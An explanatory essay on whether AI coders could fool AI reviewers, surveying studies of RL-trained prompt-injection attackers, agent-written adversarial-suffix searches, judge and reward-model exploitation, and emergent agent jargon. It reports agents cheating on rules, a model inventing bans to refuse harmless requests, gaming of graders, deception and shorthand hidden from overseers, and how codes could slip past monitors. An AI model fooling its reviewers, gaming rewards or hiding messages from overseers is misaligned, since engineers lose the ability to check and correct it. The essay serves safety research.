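Other attackers end up writing ordinary English. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues used RL to train a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer (*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, 2025). *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows one of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The model ignored a planted request to transfer $500. After 20 rounds of training, RL-Hammer got it to comply by adding commands to assume all necessary authorization was in place and to ask for no further information.

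The best evidence on recent models comes from *Climbing the Hill*, the September 2026 study of attacks on the GPT-5.6 family. Its attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained with a method from *PISmith* (2026) designed for cases where attacks rarely succeed. Training directly against GPT-5.6-Terra still failed, because the attacker had no successes to learn from.

Training the attacker on a series of harder and harder targets solved this problem. After practicing only on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. After further practice on GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded against Terra in 1.9 percent of attempts, often enough for it to learn from training against Terra directly. That training raised the rate to 18.3 percent. The finished attacker also succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, which it had not trained against, within ten attempts on 47 percent of test cases.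 The untrained Qwen model never succeeded against GPT-6-Luna.

This suggests that RL could teach the coder to fool a strong reviewer as long as the reviewer already makes occasional mistakes. But the coder might not learn to write gibberish. *Climbing the Hill* prints the attacks written for one task at four points in training, and all of them are readable. After training against GPT-4o-mini, the attacker wrote in capital letters that the user's task was canceled. After training against Terra, it calmly restated the user's request as a list of steps, with the attacker's task as step one. In this example, harder targets led to more normal text.

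The kind of text an attacker model learns to write probably depends heavily on how its training is set up. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* was told to be persuasive and authoritative, and it wrote English. AutoInject's attacker was given examples of nonsense and often produced nonsense, while LLM STINGER's score kept its suffixes close to published ones. Deng and colleagues gave their model no such hints and got gibberish, but their prompts were only two or five tokens long, which leaves little room for a sentence. So it is still unclear whether RL would favor English or gibberish without hints toward either.

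OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against that model.

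OpenAI doesn't mention unreadable strings. The only new type of attack it names is "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. There seems to be no published test of learned gibberish against the leading models of late 2026, so nobody outside the labs knows whether it would work on them.

### Giving an agent a search program

An agent that can run code doesn't have to learn to write these strings, because it can write a program that finds them. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and told them to invent a better one. The agents wrote a new search program rather than the strings themselves, ran it on a computing cluster, looked at the results and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

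In the main experiment, the programs had to find 15 tokens that would make a small open model output ten random tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best existing method by its sixth attempt, even after a tuning program had adjusted that method's settings. The researchers then used the agents' programs to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, the hardened model that AutoInject had also attacked, output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instructions. The best programs by Claude and by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.5's best program and 82 percent for the best tuned existing method.

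This is a much better result than AutoInject's 21.9 percent on the same model, but the task was easier. The programs could use the model's gradients and only had to force a single word, while AutoInject had to make an agent take an exact action using only the agent's responses. The coder's task is similar to forcing one word, because it has to get the reviewer to say "approved". If the reviewer ran on an open-weight model and the coder had a copy and some powerful chips, this method would probably be the coder's best option.

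*Claudini* reports that most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. The agents did much worse when they started with only GCG and an internet connection. Claude's best loss on the training targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03. Still, Claude found another published method online without any hint to look for one, and downloaded a small open model to use with it. Its loss of 2.12 was lower than the 3.78 that the strongest existing method reached with default settings.

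Some of the agents also cheated. After Claude ran out of real improvements in one run, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and tried one random starting point after another. GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude run was sharing its chips, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5 and restarted it from an earlier point.

Without the reviewer's weights, the coder could still use a gradient-free random search like the one in the AutoInject study. A competent coding agent could write that program in a few minutes, but running it could require sending the reviewer 260 strange submissions. The agents in *Claudini* were instructed to develop attacks, so the results don't show that an agent would start such a search on its own to get its code approved.

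### Composing a string unaided

The coder might also write a string with no special training and no search. This would be the hardest possibility to guard against, because there would be no search program or long run of failed attempts to find. But there doesn't seem to be any published test of whether a frontier model can write, without outside help, an unreadable string that steers another model.

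A language model may not be able to write such strings itself, because effective strings depend on quirks of the target that it can't observe by thinking about them. Random text doesn't seem to help either. In the AutoInject study, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 11.2 percent of the time with the attacker's instruction alone and 9.7 percent with random text around it. On Gemma3-4B, the rates were 6.7 and 5.9 percent. But current models have probably read many papers that print working suffixes, and could imitate them.

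Another part of the AutoInject study comes closest to testing this. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr switched off both the training and the comparison score, so the small Qwen model only wrote suffixes and the system kept the best. On the banking tasks, this reduced version succeeded 90.5 percent of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and 17.4 percent against GPT-5-nano, compared with 97.7 and 36.6 percent for the full system.

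The untrained model's result is less impressive given that it had Claude's examples to copy, a readable instruction in front of every suffix and many attempts at each pair. The researchers don't report sending the plain instruction alone just as many times, which they would have needed to do to learn how much the suffixes contributed.

An agent could also improve its strings by trial and error, without changes to its weights. In *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (2024), a language model wrote jailbreak suffixes, saw how the target responded and wrote better ones. These suffixes were closely related to the harmful request and included possible answers to it. The model seems to have succeeded by adding relevant content, which a person could notice.

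The examples that Claude wrote for AutoInject, on request and without optimization by the researchers, come closest to a capable model composing such strings itself. If fragments of them ended up in the suffix that worked on 70 pairs, Claude may have written something effective without any search, perhaps by imitating suffixes it had seen in training. The study doesn't report testing the original examples on their own.

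## Would ordinary training produce such strings without anyone asking?

The researchers who trained models to write attack strings did so deliberately. A company that trains a coding model only wants working code, but if another model grades that code, training can also reward the coding model for fooling the grader.

Reinforcement learning (RL) had exploited this sort of weakness before ChatGPT came out. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained players for simulated games between two humanoid robots, rewarding each player for beating a fixed opponent. Some players learned to win by collapsing into odd positions on the ground, which disrupted the opponent's movements. The opponents often did better when the researchers hid the player's position from them. So the player was winning through what its opponent saw, much as a coder might win approval through what the reviewer reads.

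### Judges that accept almost nothing

A judge model is a model that scores another model's output. Developers use judges in training when no simple test can check an answer.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described a training run that went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was right.

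During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model gave the same phrase 94 percent of the time, a stock introduction to a solution with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90 percent of the model's responses correct.

The team then tried ten near-empty responses, some of them just a punctuation mark, on other judges. On average across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67 percent of the time, GPT-4o 15 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 12 percent and OpenAI's o1 6 percent. GPT-4o's rate reached 54 percent and Claude's 58 percent on their worst combinations of response and question set.

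Bigger judges weren't always safer. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 13 percent, far less than the 72-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves, then compare the correct answer with their own solution and neglect the response. When they removed the question from the judge's prompt, the large model's error rate on grade-school math fell from 88 percent to zero, which fits that explanation. Results on general reasoning questions were mixed. The error rate fell from 51 to 5 percent on one set but only from 62 to 50 percent on another.

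This weakness was fairly easy to fix once the team knew about it. They trained a new judge with 20,000 extra examples of solutions cut off after the first sentence and labeled wrong. The new judge accepted the near-empty responses 0.1 percent of the time.

Newer judges also do better, though not uniformly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer on 471 math problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5 percent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected nearly everything, except one punctuation mark, which it accepted 85 percent of the time.

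Anyone reading these responses could see they were worthless, so they wouldn't help a coder whose messages an engineer reads. But they show that ordinary training can produce text whose effect on a judge has almost nothing to do with its meaning.

### Made-up rules in plain English

Longer training has produced more elaborate tricks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to grade responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades, used those judges to train other models, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

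Some of the small judges gave a grade without reasoning first. All the models trained with these judges learned to exploit them. Most got the top grade from the small judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the exploitation.

When the small judges reasoned before grading, the trained models got high grades from gpt-oss-120b as well. But the researchers found that one of them, a Llama-3.1-8B model, was refusing harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. In the more than 100 examples they inspected, it consistently invented a rule that banned the request, then added notes praising its own refusal.

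The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. In a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. It ranked just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. The two other models the researchers trained did much worse, so the result might depend on the starting model.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained against a small judge also fooled two much stronger judges, which is worrying for pipelines. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, which might explain why the trick carried over to that model, but not why it worked on GPT-4.1. A company that trained its coding model with one reviewer and then switched to a better one might not get rid of any tricks the model had learned.

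Other reports of judges being fooled in training also describe readable text. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models exploited a small judge by writing far too much, repeating earlier parts of the conversation and asking needless questions. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, others appeared. In *RLSR* (2025), deceptive formatting and misleading calculations fooled small judges.

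Both studies found that stronger judges were harder to fool. Claude Opus 4.5 was less susceptible to the dialogue tricks, but no model had been trained against it as the judge. A judge that resists one kind of trick may still be fooled by another. GPT-4o resisted the tricks in *RLSR* but accepted many of Zhao and colleagues' stock phrases.

### Gibberish can outscore good answers

Gibberish can raise some judges' scores more than English does, which matters if training rewards whatever raises the score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two reward models, which are judges that give the numerical scores much chatbot training tries to increase. One of them, based on Llama, had ranked first on a standard test of reward models.

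The researchers forced their attacker to produce gibberish. The attacker, an ordinary language model, wrote a response as usual, and a fixed rule then replaced every token with a different one before the reward model scored the text. One version looked up the attacker's token numbers in another model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. RL then rewarded the attacker when the resulting text scored well. The attacker had no access to the reward model's weights.

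| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from GPT-5 | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Trained gibberish, other model's vocabulary | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.8 | +14.8 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 of the attacker's responses to 100 prompts outscored GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model. The attacker's responses were mostly repeated scraps of code and fragments of different languages.

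This reveals a serious weakness in these judges, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. The random tokens scored badly, and the shuffled responses averaged −18.2 before training. So a model that starts out writing good English would usually lose points as its text became garbled, and training would push it back toward English. The token replacement avoided this problem by making the attacker start with gibberish, so training only had to find gibberish that scored higher.

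Length also mattered. In the version that used another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored only about +7 on average with the Llama-based model, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over +30. We can't infer much from this about a short code comment. These reward models also have only 8 billion parameters, and they score chat responses rather than review code.

### What strange text costs

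Developers often discourage a model from changing too much during RL by subtracting a penalty from its reward. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The evil-twins study used KL divergence to compare two prompts. Here, KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's outputs. The developer chooses β, which sets the size of the penalty.

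Suppose training gets the coder to always write one particular string of 20 tokens, and the starting model would have given each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000. The starting model's chance of writing the whole string is 1 in 10^80. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10^80, which is 20 × 9.21, or about 184 nats.

Now suppose the string raises the average reward by 0.5:

| β | Penalty | Overall change |
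|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | +0.32 |
| 0.01 | 1.84 | −1.34 |

So the string is worth writing at the lower β but not at the higher one, and the break-even β is about 0.0027. These numbers depend on the scale of the reward, since a gain of 0.5 is large if scores run from 0 to 1 and small if they run from 0 to 9.

A penalty that rules out gibberish can still allow plenty of manipulation in readable English. If each token in a 20-token sentence had a starting probability of 1 in 10, the whole sentence would come to only 46 nats. At a β of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.46, so a sentence that raised the reward by 0.5 would still yield a small net gain.

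That fits the result from Zhao and colleagues, who had set β to 0.01. Their model learned to repeat a short, common phrase rather than write anything exotic. Repeating that phrase would have added few nats of divergence.

But many developers leave the penalty out by setting β to zero, so a string that no person would write incurs no extra penalty. Lyu and colleagues didn't use one, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it hadn't improved their results. When Liu and colleagues did add one, it failed to stop models from exploiting the judges that graded without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues switched it off for their gibberish attack.

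### The model has to write the string first

Even when gibberish would earn a high reward, a model might never learn to write it, because RL can only reward outputs that the model produces. A coding agent with a 1 in 10^80 chance of writing a particular string will never write it by accident.

Lyu and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, with various judges providing the only reward. For each of the 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer, they calculated what they call its exposure:

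exposure = responses per training step × chance that the model writes the answer × chance that the judge accepts it

Each step had 256 responses, so the exposure is the expected number of rewards per step for that kind of answer at the start of training.

On its own, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. In the runs that started from this low rate, the model never learned to exploit the judge within 300 steps, including three runs with the most vulnerable of the main judges.

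The researchers then fine-tuned the model on examples that included these answers, to make it write them more often. After that, it learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone was a worse predictor, since the trick it accepted most often took over first in only 6 runs.

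Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Like AutoInject, this training grades each response against other responses to the same problem, so an accepted trick gets more credit when most of the others fail. It got about 2.6 times as much credit on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A coder would presumably be more likely to learn tricks from tasks it usually fails.

A long unreadable string could emerge if a short piece of it helped a little, so that training could build on it. *RLPrompt*, which produced gibberish without any hint to do so, wrote prompts of at most five tokens. The surprisal of a five-token string, in nats, is a quarter that of a 20-token one, so a model is vastly more likely to write it by chance. Many different strings might also work, and the model only has to find one. Nobody seems to have measured how often an ordinary model writes even slightly effective gibberish.

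Training could also replace one trick with another. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second trick replaced the first because the judge accepted the second more often and the model still wrote it occasionally. So developers who notice one trick may find a different one later.

Examples in the training data would help the coder start producing such strings, much as the nonsense in AutoInject's prompt probably helped its attacker. In six further runs, the researchers used only two kinds of trick answer, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the model learned to exploit the judge in all six. A coder that had read published attack strings might sometimes write something similar, which training could then reward.

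These experiments used one small model, short training runs and a fixed list of tricks. A larger model trained for much longer might find tricks that weren't on the list. Liu and colleagues' models improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests they took a long time to find their best trick.

### Unreadable text that nobody requested

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to a spontaneous case in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They had a small model write preambles, which are instructions placed before a question. A second model answered the question after reading the preamble, and a judge scored the answer from 1 to 10. They trained only the small model, using RL with that score as the reward.

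The judge never received the preambles, so the score didn't require them to be readable. The researchers wanted to inflate the scores, but they didn't ask for gibberish.

Small models from Cohere's Command family, when given an instruction, wrote sensible advice on how to structure an answer. A small Llama model wrote repetitive and often clumsy preambles. When the researchers stopped giving it any instruction, its preambles turned into meaningless strings of characters, but the second model's scores still went up.

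This is one model influencing another through text that people can't read, and it came from ordinary RL. But the effect was small. The Llama answers scored 8.06 on average without a preamble and 8.18 with preambles from the uninstructed model, and repeated runs with those preambles varied by about 0.12. The largest increase, from 7.29 to 7.93, came from one of the Command models.

It's also not clear that the gibberish was useful. The training included a KL penalty with a β of 0.03, so a gain of 0.12 points would offset the penalty on only 4 nats of divergence, less than a single token adds in the 20-token example. The small Llama model may have drifted into gibberish because it had no instruction to follow and little to keep it fluent.

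The preambles changed the judge's scores without making the answers better. Across the three models tested, accuracy on math and reasoning questions was 44.2 percent with instructed preambles and 45.9 percent without them. People rated one model's answers almost the same either way, at 6.24 and 6.22. Alazraki and colleagues think the judge may have been responding to a tidier layout.

Models' chains of thought could also become unreadable, because much RL training rewards only the final answer. A researcher who writes as Jozdien reported in a paper that this had happened to several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1.

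The R1 result hasn't held up well. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the experiment in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, using the same code but a different company to host the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of highly garbled responses, those scoring 7 or more, fell from 20 percent to zero. The model also got more questions right, so the original host was probably running a damaged version. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper's claims were too strong, but still thinks models may get some use out of garbled reasoning.

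Milder changes do occur. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied models that switch languages partway through their reasoning, and noted that researchers disagree about how this affects performance. In another often-cited example, odd words recur in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Researchers disagree about what caused this and whether the words do anything.

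An unreadable chain of thought is weak evidence that training would produce the coder's string, because the string has to influence the reviewer, while a chain of thought only has to be useful to the model that writes it. At most, these cases suggest that RL doesn't reliably keep text readable when readability doesn't affect the score.

### Why the search method matters

Other ways of raising a score usually produce readable text. GEPA, for example, improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. It runs the model on some tasks, then has a language model write better instructions based on the results and scores. It keeps the versions that score well and repeats the process.

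In tests on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scores, GEPA never produced completely unreadable instructions. The instructions usually described the rewarded trick in plain English. For example, one task rewarded the model for agreeing with gullible users' false beliefs. GEPA produced instructions telling the model to check whether the user tended to trust advice and, if so, to confirm the belief.

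The optimizer in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also used only readable text. The judge favored certain keywords, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with meaningless boilerplate full of them.

The methods differ in where they get new text to try:

| Search method | Source of new text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, such as GCG | Any token in the vocabulary | Gibberish |
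| RL | Whatever the model already tends to write, changed gradually by rewards | Readable at first, but can drift |
| Rewriting by a language model, such as GEPA | A language model's ideas about what might work | Readable |

The same weak judge could therefore lead to gibberish with one method and a plain English lie with another. The language model that GEPA relies on would probably write gibberish only if someone had trained it to.

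RL falls in between, and it is the method most likely to shape a real coder. The coder starts out writing normal code and comments, so the first trick it learns will probably be readable, such as a confident note that the login page has passed every test. Gibberish would be more likely after long training with little or no KL penalty, especially if only the reviewer reads the coder's comments and some training examples already contain strange strings.

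Before training the coder, a company could run GEPA against its reviewer to get a readable description of some of the tricks that raise the score. GEPA would probably miss others. In two of the three GEPA tests, a model trained with RL scored higher than a model given any of the instructions, perhaps because some of what RL teaches a model is hard to put into words.

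## Do agents that work together drift into codes humans cannot follow?

Two agents can also settle on a private code that is hard for humans to follow, like the coder's "type 4, as before", without further training if they exchange messages for long enough. In two experiments published in September 2026, language-model agents developed such codes, and newspapers soon reported that AI had invented a secret language.

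### Shared words without a plan

Long before chatbots existed, researchers studied emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signals by interacting. In one classic model, the naming game, pairs of simple simulated agents meet, propose names for something and learn from the result. No agent can see the whole group, but all of them can still end up using the same name. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) traces this work from simulations in 2006 to an experiment in 2015, in which pairs of people earned a reward for giving a face the same name. One name took over when the whole group mixed freely, but local names could survive in more restricted networks.

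*Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes a 2025 experiment in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents also formed conventions. Baronchelli, who worked on the experiment, was more troubled by the finding that a group could develop a bias its members didn't have individually.

These codes also caused alarm in 2017, when Facebook researchers let chatbots improve their negotiating by machine learning as they talked, and the bots drifted away from English. The researchers had to adjust the model, according to the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017). In early 2026, some news accounts suggested that agents on Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, had asked for an encrypted channel. A former top Facebook researcher thought the reaction resembled the 2017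 panic (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*).

### The doctor, the stranger and the sick alien

The more controlled of the September experiments used *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a platform that puts language-model agents in situations where they have to communicate. By default, the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the simulation.

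Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes scenarios in which agents developed their own language under pressure. In the main one, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colors, falls dangerously ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger at the scene who can see the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and another plays a doctor on the phone who knows the medicine but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate, so they have to be both brief and clear. They can also agree on conventions in a "postmortem" stage. Another scenario is based on the puzzle of spotting the differences between two pictures.

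An agreed code can be far shorter than English. If the doctor and the stranger replaced a 150-character instruction with a five-character code, the message would be 30 times shorter.

A shared list of codes could explain such a reduction. If the doctor only ever needs to choose among 1,000 instructions, three letters are enough to give each one its own code, since there are 26³, or 17,576, three-letter combinations. English takes more letters because it has to work for people who haven't agreed on a list.

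Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the agents' codes were compositional (each part of a message contributed to its meaning) and that the agents could build new words from existing pieces. For example, a code with one piece for each body part and one for each treatment could express a combination that had never come up before. The researchers judged the codes incomprehensible to humans.

They identified three conditions as essential for a new language to emerge:

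1. The agents were under pressure to be efficient.
2. The models behind them were strong enough.
3. The agents had the postmortem stage, where they could agree on what things would mean.

A coding pipeline could meet all of these conditions. Companies pay for every token, they tend to use strong models for code, and a shared file of lessons learned would work like a postmortem. But the postmortem could also help an overseer. Agents that agree on a new convention have to explain it to each other, presumably in English at first, so an engineer who kept those discussions might have something close to a dictionary of the code.

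Agents passed on a language more easily than they invented one. New agents learned it just by seeing it used, and they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that couldn't invent a language could still learn an existing one.

This weakens the defense of choosing a reviewer that has never worked with the coder. A new reviewer that can read old messages, or that stays in the job for a while, may still learn the code, even if it runs on a cheaper model. The same finding could help the company, because a monitor built on a small model might also be able to learn the code from the log.

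Codes don't always become more useful as agents pass them on. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned artificial languages and used them in a communication game. The paper reports that passing the languages down through generations made them easier to learn but could also leave them with degenerate vocabularies.

### Sixteen days in a simulated world

The other experiment produced most of the headlines. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a simulation for studying groups of agents over weeks, including how their behavior drifts and how different models influence each other. Its second-season results came out in September 2026, and Fernández de Lis (2026) covered them in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*.

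The company ran eight worlds under the same rules, with ten agents in each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture of models. The agents had more than 120 tools, more than 34 locations, real news, and weather that matched New York's. Nobody told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

| Model running the world | Messages the researchers could not understand |
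|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Up to 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% almost throughout |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% almost throughout |
| Grok 4.3 | World collapsed on day four |

In the top three worlds, the share rose sharply within the first few days. These numbers are tentative because Emergence ran each world only once, as Baronchelli points out. Another run might rank the models differently.

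According to Fernández de Lis, "indecipherable" here means that the researchers couldn't understand a message. This reasonably measures how well an outsider can follow the conversation, but it doesn't show that the message is impossible to decode, and many messages between human coworkers would also count as indecipherable by this definition.

Some of the agents' expressions had fairly clear meanings once the researchers had seen enough examples. Agents in the GPT world used "clean null" 863 times to mean that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed there was none. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. The researchers could not work out what other expressions meant, such as "mouthless action-change".

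A small glossary can make sense of agent messages that look like nonsense. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an Anthropic agent musing about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Baronchelli mentions that agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the agent was probably describing a paper that went through three independent reviews and became more honest after each one.

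### New language, jargon or compressed English?

The headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is much stronger than the article's summary, which refers to shorthand and new word meanings. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026), a university report on the same agents, describes what they invented as jargon.

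The agents' messages in Emergence World seem better described as jargon than as a code. Baronchelli says nobody has shown that these agents invented an entirely new language. Some of their messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. The messages with unclear terms may have been hard to understand because they had little meaning.

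The GlossoGen codes have a better claim to be called a language because their parts combine systematically, but specialists might still disagree about whether they qualify. Researchers still debate how closely emergent codes resemble natural language, according to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026).

Some of the strangeness may not come from agents talking to each other. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied how recent models write in chats, coding sessions and essays. All nine leading or near-leading models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often described lifeless things as doing what only living things normally do. One example from a coding session was "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers often call a failing test red, so this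 probably means the tests failed on the old code, as they were supposed to. An engineer could work that out, but would have to stop and think.

The researchers suspected that training for math and code rewards packing information into few tokens, without checking whether a person can follow the result. To test this, they used RL to train a small Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, and penalized longer outputs. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as with or without an optional "that", and people use both depending on the context.

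Trained with the length penalty but no KL penalty to keep it near its starting point, the model chose the shorter version almost every time. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual but didn't prevent it. The shift also extended to uses of "that" not seen in training. But the model shifted toward the shorter version in only one of four unrelated kinds of sentence, and only without the KL penalty.

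The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar, but it used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and correct English sentences, which are very different from "mouthless action-change". Such habits could make agents' messages somewhat dense from the start, but they don't easily explain why the share of incomprehensible messages in Emergence World rose so quickly after the agents began to interact. The interaction probably contributed to the rise.

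The trend isn't uniform, either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features associated with difficult text. Clark and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can reward models for communicating clearly.

### Were the agents trying to shut people out?

The headline on Fernández de Lis's article implies that the agents were seeking privacy, and there are some reasons to take the idea seriously. The article reports episodes of deliberate deception in the same experiment, so the agents were not always open. During the Hugging Face incident, agents developed shorthand on a message board hidden from their overseers. An agent that wanted privacy would also have little reason to announce it, so the lack of a stated plan is only weak evidence against the idea.

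But saving effort explains the GlossoGen results without any wish for secrecy. The task penalized slow communication, so the agents had a reason to shorten their messages whether or not humans could understand them. Pressure for efficiency was one of the conditions the researchers found essential, and nobody was trying to listen in on the doctor and the stranger.

Emergence World is harder to explain this way, because many of its expressions aren't short enough to save time. For example, one agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Imitation probably played a large part, because once a striking phrase appears in the conversation, the other agents become more likely to repeat it. "Ledger remembers who", a warning that actions would have consequences, spread from one agent and appeared nearly 5,000 times.

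Ten copies of one model might be especially prone to this, since they share the same habits. According to Downes's summary, slang was less common when agents from different models took part. Agents in the mixed world still used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settled a dispute.

There is good evidence that agents develop codes for convenience or by imitation, but little so far that they do it to exclude people. Baronchelli reaches a similar conclusion about Emergence World, where nobody has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations. A better test would be to run the same world several times and tell the agents in some of the runs that people were reading their messages. If the agents were only saving effort, this should make no difference or lead them to explain themselves more. If they became harder to understand, that would be much more worrying.

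A log that engineers can't read is a problem whatever the agents' reason for using a code. Schmidt Sciences warns that such codes would make it harder to detect cheating and collusion, learn how a group of agents reached an answer, and have a person take over from one of them. The reason mainly affects how easy the problem is to fix. Agents that use a code only to save time would probably switch back to plain English if the company asked them to.

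### A code informs the receiver

A private code and an optimized string can look equally meaningless to the engineer, but the code works because the reviewer has learned what it means, while the string doesn't depend on such learning. If "type 4" means "this login page accepts expired passwords", the reviewer gets the same information from it as from the English sentence, and can still reject the page.

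One way to make the difference precise is to compare a message m with its plain English translation t:

effect beyond meaning = P(approve | m) − P(approve | t)

If the message is an ordinary code, replacing it with a plain translation should barely change the chance of approval, because the reviewer reacts to what the message means. An optimized string may have no translation, so its effect is the difference between the chance of approval with the string and without it.

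A code can still lead to a bad verdict. "Known fault, let it through" would get the login page approved whether the coder wrote it in code or in English. The problem is the bad rule the reviewer has accepted, which the code hides from the engineer. The reviewer might also stop thinking about the rule after applying it several hundred times. The code would then work more like a button, although the reviewer could still be told to reconsider.

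Baronchelli saw something similar in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents' conventions helped them organize the attack but didn't cause it. Jack Clark (2026) goes further in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, arguing that new ways of communicating could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own.

### How a code could hide steering

The simplest way a private code could help one agent steer another is by hiding ordinary persuasion. If the coder uses a code that only the reviewer understands to argue that expired passwords don't matter, the engineer can't read the argument and object. The reviewer might still disagree, but if it were persuaded, nobody would be there to correct it.

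A code could also make an optimized string harder to notice. Suppose a monitor checks a log of 1,000 messages and flags every one that a person can't understand. If the agents write as clearly as those in the Qwen and Mistral worlds, the engineer has fewer than 50 flagged messages to check. If they write like the agents in the GPT world, the engineer has nearly 500. An optimized string would be easy to miss among that many, and the engineer might well mistake it for more shorthand.

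An optimized string might pass for a code word that the agents had agreed on, and an engineer used to very short codes would have no obvious way to tell the two apart. The gibberish prompts from *RLPrompt* were short enough to pass, though nobody seems to have tested whether a string of two to five tokens could change a strong reviewer's verdict.

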